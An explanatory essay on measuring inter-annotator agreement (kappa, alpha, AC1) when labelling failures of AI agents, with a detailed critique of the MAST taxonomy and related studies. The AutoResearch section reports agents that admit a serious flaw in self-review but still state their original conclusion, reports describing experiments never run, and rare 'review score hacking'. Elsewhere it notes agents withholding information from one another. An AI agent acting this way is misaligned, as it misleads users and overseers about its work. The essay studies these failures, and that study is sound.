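# Annotator disagreement and the classification of AI agent failures

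## What agreement scores measure, and four explanations for a low one

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database and reading the results. The software around the agent usually records each run in a trace, which contains the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in order. Each recorded unit of activity in the trace, such as a single model call, is a span. When a run fails, developers and researchers read the trace to find out what went wrong. To compare hundreds of failed runs systematically, they use a taxonomy, which names and defines failure modes (recurring ways in which a run goes wrong) and groups them into categories. The taxonomy and the rules and examples for applying it make up the codebook.

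Annotators who apply the same codebook to the same trace often choose different labels. Research teams therefore ask two or more people to label a sample of traces independently, and report inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often the labels match. Agreement can be low because an annotator was careless, because the categories are poorly defined, or because some traces support more than one label.

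### One failed run, two labels

In an invented example, a user asks an agent for the total of a company's unpaid invoices from March. The agent queries the accounts database, which returns forty rows followed by a line saying there are more on the next page. The agent adds up the forty amounts and reports the sum as the March total. The sum is too low because it omits the twelve invoices on the second page.

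The codebook includes the failure modes "ignored tool output", for runs in which the agent overlooks information that a tool returned, and "no verification", for runs in which it presents a result without checking it. Annotator A chooses "ignored tool output" because the agent could have read the line about further rows. Annotator B chooses "no verification" because counting the March invoices would have exposed the gap. Both read the trace correctly and agree on every event in it, but their labels call for different repairs. A's label calls for a change in how the agent handles long results, and B's calls for a checking step before the final answer.

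### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest score is percent agreement, the percentage of traces to which two annotators give the same label. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures, give two reasons why percent agreement is hard to compare across studies. The first is that taxonomies with fewer labels produce more agreement by chance. Annotators who pick at random will agree half of the time if there are two equally likely labels, but only a third of the time if there are three. The second is that chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the others. If 95% of the items belong to one category and 5% to the other, two annotators who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

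Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement the annotators achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Cohen estimated p_e from how often each annotator used each label. For every label, he multiplied the share of items that one annotator gave it to by the share that the other gave it to, then added up the products.

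In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. One coder labels 40 as statements, the other labels 30, and they agree on 70 utterances. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54. The coders' share of the possible agreement beyond chance, κ, is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35.

Kappa's estimate of chance agreement depends on a modelling assumption, and other assumptions give other scores. Scott's pi, an older relative of kappa, pools the two coders' label frequencies into a single distribution and gives 0.34 on the same data. The coefficient S assumes that coders labelling blindly would use all categories equally often, and it gives 0.40. Adding categories that nobody uses raises S, which is a drawback for anyone designing a failure taxonomy.

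### More annotators, missing labels and several labels per trace

Cohen's kappa compares exactly two annotators. Fleiss' kappa handles any fixed number by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. If three annotators read the invoice trace and two choose "ignored tool output" while the third chooses "no verification", one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the trace has an agreement of 1/3. In general, if x_c of J annotators choose category c, the item's agreement is Σ x_c(x_c − 1) / (J(J − 1)), in the notation of *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023). The mean of this quantity over all items is p_o, and p_e is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all the labels. Because p_e pools the labels of all annotators, Fleiss' kappa is an extension of Scott's pi and not of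 Cohen's kappa, despite its name.

Fleiss' formula requires the same number of labels on every item. Where annotators have divided the traces among themselves or skipped some, researchers turn to Krippendorff's alpha, which works with disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if labels were assigned to items by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculates both from pairs of labels within an item, so a missing label only removes some pairs. His worked example has four observers and twelve items, with 7 of the 48 possible labels missing. One item has a single label, which drops out because it has no pair. The remaining 40 labels give α = 0.743 when every mismatch counts in full. Alpha can also treat some disagreements as milder than others, and if the same labels are numbers on an evenly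 spaced scale, α rises to 0.849. Failure modes are names with no order, so the stricter first version is the relevant one.

In their usual form, all of these coefficients assume single-label coding, in which each annotator gives each trace exactly one label. This restriction may have caused the disagreement over the invoice trace, because annotators A and B might both have been willing to record both failures. In multi-label coding, an annotator marks every failure mode that applies. Each mode in effect becomes a separate yes/no question about each trace, so two annotators can partly agree. One approach that Moons and Vandervieren describe divides the number of categories that both annotators chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If A marks both modes and B marks only "no verification", their overlap is 1/2.

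More often, researchers compute a kappa for each category and combine the results. A plain average fails when neither annotator uses one of the categories, because p_e for that category is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Pooling avoids this by averaging the p_o values and the p_e values first, then applying the formula once. Moons and Vandervieren cite a 2008 simulation study in which the pooled kappa was nearly always closer to the true kappa than the plain average.

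Either way, the combined score can hide a category that annotators apply inconsistently. Suppose a taxonomy has ten failure modes and each of two annotators marks each mode in 20 of 100 traces. For nine of the modes, they mark 18 traces in common, which gives p_o = 0.96, p_e = 0.68 and κ = 0.875. For the tenth, they mark only four in common, the number expected by chance, so κ = 0. The pooled kappa over all ten is still 0.79. Percent agreement is higher still, at 93% overall and 68% for the tenth mode, where 64 of the 68 agreements are traces that neither annotator marked.

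Agreement can vary widely between categories in the same taxonomy. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider, 2026) sorts users' questions about software along four dimensions. In a dataset with three raters, Fleiss' kappa for the individual categories of one dimension ranged from 0.25 to 0.83. Agreement also depended heavily on what was counted. In an earlier trial, two raters agreed on 75% of the single assignments but gave the same label on all four dimensions to only 35 of 104 reviews.

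### When one label dominates

Kappa's behavior surprises many users when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, two annotators might decide whether a label applies to each of 100 traces and agree on 80.

| | Each applies the label to 50 traces | Each applies the label to 90 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Both apply it | 40 | 80 |
| Only one annotator applies it | 20 | 20 |
| Neither applies it | 40 | 0 |
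| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| κ | 0.60 | −0.11 |

If both annotators apply the label to half the items, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. If both apply it to 90% of the items, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, slightly above the observed 0.80. This is the prevalence effect, which some papers call the kappa paradox.

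Recent studies often encounter it. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators rated the form of machine-written summaries. They gave identical ratings in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, but almost all of the ratings were 4 or 5, and weighted kappa was −0.11. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, kappa was exactly 0 on subsets where one annotator gave every item the same label. If one annotator always answers "yes", observed and expected agreement both equal the other annotator's share of "yes" answers, so their difference, the numerator of kappa, is 0.

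One response is to change the chance correction. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) starts with an example in which two raters classify 125 people as having or lacking a trait. They agree on 94% of them, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet argues that the usual correction is too severe because it treats every rating as a possible guess, whereas raters guess only occasionally. In his model, chance agreement requires that at least one rater guesses and that the two ratings then match. For a yes/no question, the probability of a match after a guess is 1/2. How often raters guess can't be observed, so Gwet approximates it by how evenly the answers are spread, 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. Multiplying the two gives p_e = 2π(1 − π), which he puts into the usual formula to get his coefficient, AC1. If raters agree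 on 80% of items and use the label 50% of the time, AC1 and kappa are both 0.60. If they use it 90% of the time, p_e falls to 0.18 and AC1 is 0.76.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends AC1 based on a real case in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. On the question of whether a trial had randomised individuals or communities, the evaluators agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881.

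The main objection, from Vach and Gerke (2023) in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, is that AC1 subtracts an expected disagreement from an observed agreement, because 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent raters will disagree. For a fixed level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become more lopsided, when a correction for easy agreement should make it fall. If two annotators each apply a label to 90% of traces at random, they will agree on about 82% of them, and AC1 will be 0.78 even though their labels are unrelated. The 80% agreement in the table is the lowest possible when both annotators use the label 90% of the time.

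For failure taxonomies, this objection seems the stronger argument. In the lopsided column, the annotators mark twenty traces as exceptions between them and agree on none of them. The numbers would be the same if each annotator found a rare failure mode in 10 of 100 traces, but never in the same trace. Knowing that they agreed 80% of the time would not help a team locate that failure. Gwet's model also assumes that any rating that is not a guess is correct, so it cannot account for two annotators who are both certain and still disagree, as A and B were about the invoice trace. In the trial data, AC1 for study design was 0.781, but Zec and colleagues note that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the rarer designs from the common one, which makes the score less reassuring.

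A low kappa on lopsided data is still hard to interpret, because a few traces can change it a lot. If the annotators in the 90% column had agreed on five of their exceptions, observed agreement would have risen from 80% to 90% and kappa from −0.11 to 0.44. In the randomisation example, the 95% confidence interval for kappa ran from −1 to 1. It is therefore sensible to report several measures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of LLM judges (language models that assign the labels in place of people), gives alpha, pairwise kappa and percent agreement together for this reason. Publishing the full table of each annotator's labels is better still, because every coefficient can be calculated from it.

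### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Papers often describe a kappa value with a word, usually from the scale in Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. On this scale, a negative kappa is "poor" and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect". The range from 0 to 0.80 is split into four equal bands, which in ascending order are "slight", "fair", "moderate" and "substantial". Landis and Koch did not base these bands on evidence. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patient records into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis.

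*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints the Landis and Koch scale next to a version by the statistician Douglas Altman, which calls a kappa of 0.15 "poor" instead of "slight" and one of 0.7 "good" instead of "substantial". Content analysts, who code texts for social research, tend to follow Krippendorff's stricter cut-off of 0.8 or a compromise at 0.67. The choice of coefficient may decide whether a score near a cut-off passes, since Cohen's and Fleiss' ways of estimating chance agreement can put the same data on different sides of 0.67. The Landis and Koch scale is unsuitable for AC1, because AC1 values are nearly always higher than kappa values. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* repeats this warning for medical readers.

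The number of categories also affects which band a result falls in. Suppose that two annotators each find the right label 85% of the time, that all labels are equally common, and that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels. Their kappa is 0.49 ("moderate") with two labels and 0.69 ("substantial") with ten, although their accuracy is the same. How much agreement is enough depends on the use. Roughly ranking common failures requires less agreement than estimating how often a rare one occurs.

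### Four explanations for a low score

The multiple sclerosis records also show how little we can learn from a score about its cause. Of 149 patients in Winnipeg, the Winnipeg neurologist classed 84 as certain cases and his colleague in New Orleans classed 44 that way. They agreed on 43% of the patients, and kappa is about 0.21. That value is compatible with four explanations: one of them read the records hastily, nobody had clearly defined the boundary between "certain" and "probable", the records contained too little information to decide, or the two men held different views about how much evidence a grave diagnosis requires.

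According to Artstein and Poesio, annotators are inconsistent either because some of them are wrong or because the annotation scheme does not suit the data. Later writers have argued that this is too narrow. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) argues that some disagreement reflects real properties of the text, and *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) adds the annotator's background and beliefs. Together, these give four explanations, and small changes to the invoice trace produce an example of each.

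An annotation error is a label that the annotator would withdraw after a careful second look under the same rules. For example, annotator B might have scrolled past the line about further rows, concluded that the database had silently returned incomplete data, and chosen a label for faulty tools. B would readily change the label if shown the line. Kraus and Kroll count both such slips and disagreement caused by unclear guidelines as noise. The two are worth separating here because a second look corrects only the slips.

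The original trace illustrates a category fault, a defect in the taxonomy itself. "Ignored tool output" and "no verification" overlap, and the codebook has no rule about which takes precedence. The labels are also at different levels, since the first describes the agent's mistake and the second describes the lack of a safeguard that would have caught it. A and B would still disagree after rereading the trace ten times. A new rule, for example that annotators should label the earliest mistake, would resolve the disagreement. Baden and colleagues describe a similar case where the meaning of a text is clear but the categories offer interchangeable ways of recording it. They class this as valid disagreement, and they are right that the annotators have done nothing wrong. In a failure taxonomy, however, the designers can often remove the overlap.

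Better definitions do not help when a case is underdetermined, meaning that the evidence and the rules leave more than one label defensible. Suppose the trace shows the database's full reply but not the text that the surrounding software passed to the model, and this software sometimes cuts off long replies. The agent may have received the notice and overlooked it, or it may never have received it, in which case the fault lies elsewhere. Two annotators can understand the codebook perfectly and still choose different labels. Baden and colleagues distinguish texts that offer too few cues from texts that offer too many. Traces can also have the second problem, since a long run may contain two separate mistakes, either of which would have made the total wrong, while the codebook requires annotators to choose one.

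Finally, annotators may differ in perspective. Suppose the user's word "unpaid" might or might not have covered disputed invoices, the agent left these out without asking, and the codebook has a failure mode for runs in which a competent assistant would have asked. An accountant may find the omission inexcusable, while an engineer who leaves agents running overnight may think a question to an absent user would have been worse. Both know the facts and are following the rule, but they don't share the standard on which it depends. Kraus and Kroll expect such disagreement wherever a task makes annotators draw on their own experience and beliefs, such as deciding whether a remark is sexist, and they want researchers to record and analyse it. Perspectivism, the view that reasoned differences of this kind are data that a majority vote should not erase, has grown into a research programme of its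 own.

The four explanations overlap. If a codebook required agents to always ask about ambiguous terms, the accountant and the engineer would give the same label, even if the engineer disagreed with the rule. Whether a disagreement should be fixed or preserved depends partly on what the taxonomy is for. All four explanations may also contribute to a single low score, and no coefficient can show how much each contributes. Separating them takes further evidence, such as how annotators respond when they reread the disputed traces.

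### Reliability and validity

Agreement scores measure reliability, which is whether the labels repeat when someone else applies the same codebook. Validity is whether the labels track something real or useful, such as the actual cause of the failure or the repair that would prevent it. Artstein and Poesio share the conventional view that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it, since two observers may have the same prejudice and both be wrong.

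Kraus and Kroll retell a case from research on television violence in which a UCLA team concentrated on getting its coders to agree, and succeeded. The resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a judgement few viewers would have shared. A failure taxonomy can easily have the same problem. If annotators had to choose whichever applicable mode comes first in the codebook, A and B would agree perfectly on the invoice trace, but the label would depend on the order of the codebook.

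Baden and colleagues go further and dispute that agreement is always necessary. If a text has two meanings, they argue, a codebook that pushes every coder towards one of them is "buying reliability at the cost of validity". They do not excuse every low score, because they separate disagreement that would recur with new coders from mere failure to replicate. But their argument does mean that when kappa rises after a codebook revision, the new rules may have removed a confusion, or they may have told the annotators which of two defensible answers to write down. To judge the labels on the invoice trace, one would have to try the repairs they suggest. If the agent learns to fetch the second page and the totals come out right, A's label was useful, whether or not B agreed with it.

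## MAST: a failure taxonomy rewritten until its annotators agreed

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, for systems in which several language-model agents divide a task between them, often under job titles such as programmer, reviewer or chief executive. When three annotators tried a draft on five traces, their agreement was poor. After they discussed their differences and rewrote the definitions, kappa rose steeply, and their labels for five more traces were nearly identical. The evidence that the draft taxonomy was at fault is much better than the evidence that the revision fixed it.

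### Fourteen modes from 150 traces

Cemri and colleagues began without a list of failures. Six experts read about 150 traces of programming and mathematics tasks from five open-source systems and noted every kind of failure they saw. This is open coding, the first step of grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive their categories from the data. The experts compared each observation with earlier ones, regrouped them, and stopped when they found no new kinds of failure in further traces, a point called theoretical saturation. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them.

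The final version of MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. Five are system design issues, such as disobeying the task specification, repeating steps or losing the conversation history. Six fall under inter-agent misalignment, including withholding information from another agent, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own stated reasoning. The three task verification modes are stopping too early, checking too little and checking incorrectly.

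MAST uses multi-label coding, so annotators answer 14 yes/no questions about each trace. In one trace, a supervisor agent tries to log in to a phone app with an email address. The agent in charge of the app has documentation specifying a phone number as the username, but it replies only that the credentials are incorrect, and the logins keep failing. Cemri and colleagues use the trace to illustrate information withholding. They also note that the supervisor never asked for clarification. Failing to ask is a separate failure mode in MAST, and an annotator can record both.

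### Agreement over three rounds

In each round, three annotators independently labelled five traces drawn at random from the original collection, then met to settle their differences. Afterwards they reworded definitions and split, merged, added or dropped modes. The April 2025 version of the paper reports kappas of 0.24, 0.92 and 0.84 for the three successive rounds. With the definitions fixed, a further round on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems not used to develop the taxonomy, gave a kappa of 0.79.

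The paper's abstract reports a kappa of 0.88, the mean of 0.92 and 0.84. The latest version, from October 2025, omits the separate figures but is consistent with them, describing 0.88 as the average "in the final rounds". The mean of all three rounds would be 0.67, but leaving out the first is defensible because the annotators later replaced the definitions they used in it. However, the 0.88 is based on ten traces, and a reader could easily assume it covers the 150 traces mentioned in the same sentence of the abstract.

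We can estimate how much information ten traces contain from the results of the LLM judge that Cemri and colleagues tested against their experts' labels. The judge agreed with the experts on 94% of yes/no decisions. It found 77% of the modes the experts had marked, and 83.3% of its marks were correct. If the experts answered "yes" in a fraction q of all decisions, the judge missed 0.23q and wrongly added 0.77q × (1/0.833 − 1), or about 0.15q. These errors must add up to 6% of decisions, so q is about 0.16, or roughly two modes per trace.

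At that rate, five traces give each annotator 70 decisions and about eleven marks. If two annotators each place eleven marks and have four in common, they agree on 80% of the decisions and their kappa is 0.24, the value from the first round. With nine marks in common, kappa is 0.78, and with ten it is 0.89. The differences between 0.92, 0.84 and 0.79 therefore amount to about one mark per pair of annotators, which is too small to show a trend. The rise from 0.24 is far larger and harder to attribute to chance, although a batch of traces with obvious failures would also have raised the score.

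The kappa of 0.88 gives almost no evidence about whether annotators can recognise some rare failure modes. Conversation reset, information withholding and ignoring another agent's input each account for about 2% of the labels or less in the full dataset of 1,642 traces. An agreement test on ten traces would contain about 22 labels, and on average fewer than one for each of these modes.

### Better definitions or shared habits

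Three facts suggest that the revision repaired real faults. The annotators labelled different traces in each round, so they could not repeat answers they had already settled. The group needed to split some modes and merge others, which carelessness alone in the first round would not explain. And the score of 0.79 came from new systems and a new kind of task, which suggests that the definitions do not depend on quirks of the five systems from which the experts derived them.

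However, the people who rewrote the definitions also applied them. They spent about ten hours resolving disagreements over fifteen traces, or forty minutes per trace. After three people have argued that long over whether a hasty code review counts as "incomplete" or "incorrect" verification, each will know how the others see it, even if nobody adds the ruling to the codebook. They can then agree on the next trace for reasons a newcomer could not find in the codebook. The later tests do not rule this out. The traces in every round came from the collection the experts had studied to build the taxonomy, and the extra round added new systems but, as far as the paper reports, no new annotators.

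The LLM judge provides some indirect evidence, since it had no access to the experts' discussions. Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the traces and the written definitions, and its kappa with the experts was 0.58. When they added worked examples from the experts' labels, kappa rose to 0.77. The experts may have shared conventions that the definitions leave out and the examples convey, or o1 may have been bad at applying abstract definitions to very long traces, a problem the examples helped with. The sample is again small, because the experts' agreement studies covered 21 traces, or 294 decisions, so o1's improvement in accuracy from 89% to 94% comes to fifteen decisions at most.

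Later users of MAST have only the text to work from. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to match three case studies of failed group forecasts to MAST modes. Two fit, but the third "does not map cleanly to a single MAST entry". The study assigns it to the nearest one, FM-2.4, which it describes as agents settling on different interpretations of the same target. In MAST, however, FM-2.4 is information withholding. This may be only a slip, but three people who wrote the list together would be unlikely to make it.

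*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reuses the automated judge's original prompt and definitions but replaces o1 with gpt-5-mini. After training with a new method, the share of conversations with coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, and the share with verification or termination failures fell from 58.8% to 53.5%. The kappa of 0.77 was measured with o1 on other traces, so we can't use it to determine whether a difference of five or six points exceeds gpt-5-mini's error.

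Cemri and colleagues also have some evidence on whether the labels lead to useful repairs. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, they had seen a junior agent end discussions before its superior had agreed. Letting only superiors close a discussion and giving reviewers more detailed instructions raised the number of successes on 32 programming tasks from 8 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%). A redesigned workflow, which ended only when a senior agent confirmed that the programmers had dealt with all the review comments, raised it to 13 (40.6%). The repairs evidently addressed a real problem, although a developer might have thought of them after reading the traces without any taxonomy.

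### Overlaps that high agreement can hide

Annotators can also agree well on categories that overlap. Cemri and colleagues calculated how often pairs of modes occur in the same traces. The highest correlation, 0.63, is between loss of conversation history and conversation reset. MAST defines loss of conversation history as an unexpected truncation of context in which the agent reverts to an earlier state of the conversation, and conversation reset as an unexpected restart of the dialogue that may lose context and progress. These definitions describe nearly the same event. If the annotators always mark both modes when they see it, their kappa on both will be perfect.

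This overlap matters because MAST puts the two modes in different categories, loss of history under system design issues and a reset under inter-agent misalignment. Cemri and colleagues cite the low correlations between the three categories, from 0.17 to 0.32, as evidence that the categories capture different things. But each category pools several modes, so the correlation between two categories can be low even when a mode in one overlaps with a mode in the other.

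Two definitions can be highly correlated without describing the same failure. Step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions have a correlation of 0.55, because an agent that does not know when to stop tends to repeat itself. But repetition can also occur without the other failure. When ChatDev ran on the Qwen2.5-Coder model, the judge found repetition in 96 of 100 traces and unawareness of termination conditions in 94. When MetaGPT, another simulated software company, ran on the same model, the counts were 35 and 3. So these seem to be distinct failures, one of which often causes the other. Loss of history and conversation reset are harder to separate. On the CodeLlama model, ChatDev had 46 traces with the former and 50 with the latter, and MetaGPT had 23 and 9. Cemri and colleagues warn that similar symptoms may lead automated judges to confuse different root causes.

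### A second annotator who did not write the codebook

The more recent *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) tested its codebook on someone less invested in it. The study collected 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. Each failure, called an episode, has four labels: who or what was responsible (the agent, its surroundings or both), one of 65 failure types, one of five stages in the workflow, and one of six capabilities, such as reasoning or carrying out actions.

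In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to ambiguous boundary cases and inconsistent readings of the finer labels, so they too revised their codebook. Many of the new rules concern priority. Under one of them, annotators choose the stage where the defect entered the workflow, if the evidence shows it, and otherwise the stage where it first became visible. In the invoice trace, the defect entered when the agent passed over the line about further rows, so this rule favours annotator A. The missing check would go unrecorded, because each episode gets only one primary stage.

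Li and colleagues then froze the rules and brought in a second annotator with 14 years of experience in computer science. This person practised on a separate set of episodes and then labelled 150 GitHub episodes and 80 records from papers without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa with the original annotations was as follows:

| | Responsibility | Stage | Capability | Failure type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
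| GitHub episodes | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Records from papers | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

These values are lower than those for MAST, but they are stronger evidence that the written rules work. The sample is much larger, and the second annotator had to rely more on the codebook and less on past discussions. The second annotator may still have picked up some unwritten conventions during the practice session. The scores are also not directly comparable, since choosing one of 65 types is a different task from answering 14 yes/no questions. Given how often each type occurs on GitHub, a kappa of 0.65 means the two annotators chose different types for roughly three in ten episodes.

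An LLM reviewer, DeepSeek-V3.1, agreed with the human labels more closely than the second annotator did, with a kappa of 0.81 for GitHub failure types. Li and colleagues rightly treat this as auxiliary evidence. They had used LLM suggestions to propose candidate labels, which may have made the primary annotator's labels more similar to the reviewer's.

Their codebook also lets annotators label responsibility as "mixed" when the agent and its surroundings both contributed, or when the evidence does not favour either. This spares annotators from guessing, but the label then covers both failures that need two repairs and failures that need better logs. Annotators applied it to only ten of the 1,196 GitHub episodes. More were probably unclear, given how often two careful annotators differed on responsibility.

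### A group of categories that stayed uncertain

Repeated revision does not affect every category equally. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out a whole research project, from the first hypothesis to the written report, and sorted their failures into 45 patterns under four root causes. Three experts labelled a sample of 50 runs and revised the taxonomy over five rounds until they reached a consensus, with a kappa of 0.85 in the final round. Fifty runs with 45 patterns each are a far better basis for measuring agreement than five traces with 14 modes, but if the later rounds included runs that the experts had already discussed, they agreed partly because they remembered those discussions.

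Even after five rounds, Fei and colleagues treat one of the four groups, "Cognitive Depth & Adaptability", as less certain. It covers shallow reasoning, passive self-review and failure to change a plan. They explain that failures are easier to judge when they leave a concrete trace, such as a code file that contradicts the report. Good researchers may disagree about whether an agent was sceptical enough about a surprising result. Further rewriting might produce a rule that everyone follows, but it would not settle how much doubt was appropriate.

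The group is too important to set aside, because it contains 13 of the 45 patterns and 27.6% of the 12,712 failures counted. It also includes the most frequent pattern, which appeared in 660 of 800 runs, where the agent finds a serious flaw during its self-review but still reports its original conclusion. Fei and colleagues rely heavily on this pattern for their main finding, that agents lack the habit of checking and revising their own work. The pattern is probably among the easier ones in the group to verify, because an annotator can point to the passage that admits the flaw and the conclusion that ignores it. Agreement figures for each pattern would show how much the group's uncertainty affects the main finding.

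Their automated judges show that annotators can also disagree because they work from different evidence, even if the categories are clear. A single call to a language model that read only the transcript reached a kappa of 0.53 with the experts on individual patterns. An agent that could also open the files and rerun the code reached 0.75. The agent also followed a more detailed procedure, so access to files may not explain the whole difference. Still, a transcript alone does not show that a report describes an experiment the code never ran. The agent's kappa rose to 0.83 when only the four root causes were compared, so some of its disagreements with the experts were between patterns with the same cause.

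At the other extreme, two of the 45 patterns almost never occurred. Fei and colleagues found one case of "review score hacking" and three of "hallucinated reviewing", and they consider all four borderline. They note that their example of review score hacking overlaps with two other patterns. Patterns this rare barely affect kappa, because annotators almost always agree that they are absent.

### Failures that no category covers

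A taxonomy can also lack a category for some failures, and an agreement score will not reveal the gap. MAST has a mode for ignoring another agent's input but none for ignoring a tool's output. If annotators A and B applied it to the invoice trace, A would find no direct equivalent of "ignored tool output" and might join B in marking "no or incomplete verification". The two would agree perfectly, but their labels would no longer record that the agent had overlooked the notice. If the database had been offline, both annotators might have marked nothing, and each of the 14 unmarked modes would have counted as an agreement.

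Li and colleagues tried to measure how much MAST leaves out. They matched their 65 failure types to its 14 modes and found that 63% of the GitHub episodes and 67% of the records from papers belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. They also inspected a random sample of 50 episodes individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. Matching by type had left 33 of the same 50 without a counterpart.

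Much of this gap comes from a difference in scope. MAST describes how agents fail to work together, and Cemri and colleagues do not claim that it covers every failure. Over a quarter of the GitHub episodes are failures of external tools or interfaces, which there is little reason to include in a taxonomy of agent teamwork. Each of the 14 MAST modes does correspond to at least one of the 65 types, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination. The gap becomes a problem when someone applies MAST to single agents that mostly call tools and treats the resulting percentages as a complete account of what went wrong.

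The two methods of judging coverage gave the same answer for only 36 of the 50 episodes. The totals imply that both classed 29 episodes as inexpressible and 7 as expressible. Chance agreement is 0.78 × 0.66 + 0.22 × 0.34 = 0.59, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.32, which is no better than in the taxonomy's pilot round. Whether a category covers a case depends on how broadly one reads its definition, and so does the figure of 39 out of 50. The 29 episodes that both methods classed as inexpressible are a safer estimate, and they are still more than half of the sample.

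To test their taxonomy's coverage, Li and colleagues searched for papers published after their first collection and found 12 studies with 69 failures. They assigned 68 of these to existing types without changing the codebook, the exception being a case of "context collapse". This is a good result, although the 65 types include general codes for failures whose source is clear but whose mechanism is not, so a failure can fit the taxonomy even if no specific type describes it. One of these general codes accounts for 77 of the GitHub episodes.

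The size of the original sample also limits coverage. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed traces into 6 broad categories, 11 subcategories and 26 detailed labels, then tests how many of these appear in smaller samples. Fifty traces were enough to find every category and subcategory, but on average only 80.8% of the detailed labels. That share rose to 91.9% with 200 traces and 99.2% with 2,000. If the same curve held for MAST, its experts would have found between 81% and 92% of the detailed failure modes in their 150 traces, even though they had stopped seeing new ones. The true share could be lower, because this calculation counts only failures that appear somewhere in the 3,211 traces. Misreading a tool's output, which is close to annotator A's diagnosis of the invoice trace, was among the labels that took longest to appear.

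## SymFail: one weak category among four

A single kappa for all 14 MAST modes does not show which ones annotators find hard to apply. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) condensed MAST into four categories, labelled 536 failed runs with them, and published an agreement score for each category. Three of the scores are close to 0.7, but the score for "repeated or stalled progress" is only 0.374. They attribute the low score to a vague category boundary, but their figures are at least as consistent with annotators often leaving the label out.

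### Four categories and four annotators

The SymFail dataset comes from 200 web tasks, such as working out the refund due on cancelled orders. Luan and colleagues ran each task once on three frameworks for building multi-agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), and 536 of the 600 runs failed the benchmarks' automatic checks. After practising on example traces, three annotators independently labelled every failed run. They marked all the categories that applied, chose one as primary, and picked the earliest step at which someone could have corrected an error that led to the failure. A fourth annotator then read each trace and the three sets of labels, wrote the final record, and could overrule all three annotators.

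| Category | MAST modes it draws on | Fleiss' κ | Pairwise agreement | Share of traces in final annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: task-constraint violation | Disobeying the task specification | 0.696 | 93.9% | 82% |
| C2: repeated or stalled progress | Step repetition; unawareness of termination conditions | 0.374 | 79.2% | 54% |
| C3: unresolved runtime condition | Failure to ask for clarification; task derailment (extended to cover execution errors) | 0.718 | 86.2% | 54% |
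| C4: plan-action-outcome inconsistency | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 0.688 | 88.4% | 87% |

Luan and colleagues describe SymFail's four categories as the four most prevalent patterns in MAST, but the ranking depends on which modes one merges. In Cemri and colleagues' figures, the modes for missing and incorrect verification together make up 17.3% of all labels, more than the MAST modes behind C1, C3 or C4. SymFail has no verification category, so annotator B, who blamed a missing check for the wrong invoice total, would have had no obvious category for it.

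Agreement falls when the whole record has to match. All three annotators marked exactly the same set of categories in 52% of traces, and the same set, primary category and step in only 39%. All three chose the same step in 74% of traces, so they agreed more often on where a run went wrong than on how to describe it.

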